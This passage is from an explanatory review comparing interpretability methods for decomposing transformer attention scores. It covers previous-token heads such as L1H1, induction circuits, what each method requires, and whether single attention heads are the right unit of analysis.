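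*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* used an earlier version of this approach to recover a toy induction circuit. It found one part in each query and key matrix and 11 in the second layer's value matrix. In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues closely examined the second layer, where head L1H1 looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. The attention to recent tokens came mostly from one query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token. These two parts interacted strongly at short distances in L1H1 and in other heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had hardly any effect.

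### What each method requires

| | Feature pairs | Contrastive covariance | Singular vectors | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A trained dictionary and labels | A chosen property and matched examples | Nothing for the split; trained weights to select directions for a task | A decomposition trained on the whole model |
| Adds up to the score | Yes, with bias and error terms | Yes, with a remainder | Yes, if all directions stay | Yes, with a leftover term |
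| Test by intervention | Removing one key feature stopped a repetition | Exchanging directions moved much of the attention | Keeping a few directions preserved much of the behaviour on some tasks | Removing one query part cut recent attention in several heads |

The parts in all four splits can be made to add up to the original, so that property is no reason to prefer one split over another. The interventions by Kamath and colleagues give the most direct evidence about induction, because changing a named part of the match stopped the repetition, but they used only a few prompts. Contrastive covariance has been tested more broadly on other kinds of heads, but it can find only properties that someone thought to look for. The training method of Ahmad and colleagues rewards directions that preserve the output, so its success is better evidence of how few directions a task needs than of what those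 directions mean. Parameter decomposition has the strictest training test, but that test was in a small model.

### Is the head the right unit?

Bushnaq and colleagues' result complicates the usual picture, in which one previous-token head supplies an induction head. The heads share the mechanism that makes them attend to recent tokens, but they don't appear to move the same information. The directions their OV circuits read overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads together can carry more information about a token than one could, though they describe the evidence as weak.

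If a later induction head matched information from several such heads, a source split would show several moderate components instead of one large one, and removing L1H1 would leave part of the match intact. In Redwood's two-layer model, by contrast, a single previous-token head supplied most of the relevant information in the induction heads' keys, so the degree of sharing probably varies between models. Bushnaq and colleagues closely study three attention behaviours, none of which is induction.

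One head can also have several functions. L1H1 attends to punctuation and line breaks as well as to the previous token, using the same query part with a different key part. The head that attends within years also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to an earlier one. A map named after such a head can therefore combine unrelated information.

Some methods replace heads with learned units. The multi-token transcoders described in the Transformer Circuits Thread give each feature its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. Luger and colleagues object that each feature in such methods writes in only one direction. Copying any one of thousands of tokens requires many directions, so these methods split induction into many features even if it is a single behaviour.

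Heads still matter for explaining attention patterns, because each head applies its own softmax, which weighs keys against each other only within that head. A part that spans five heads therefore contributes to five separate softmaxes, and the same contribution to the score can determine where one head attends but be irrelevant in another.
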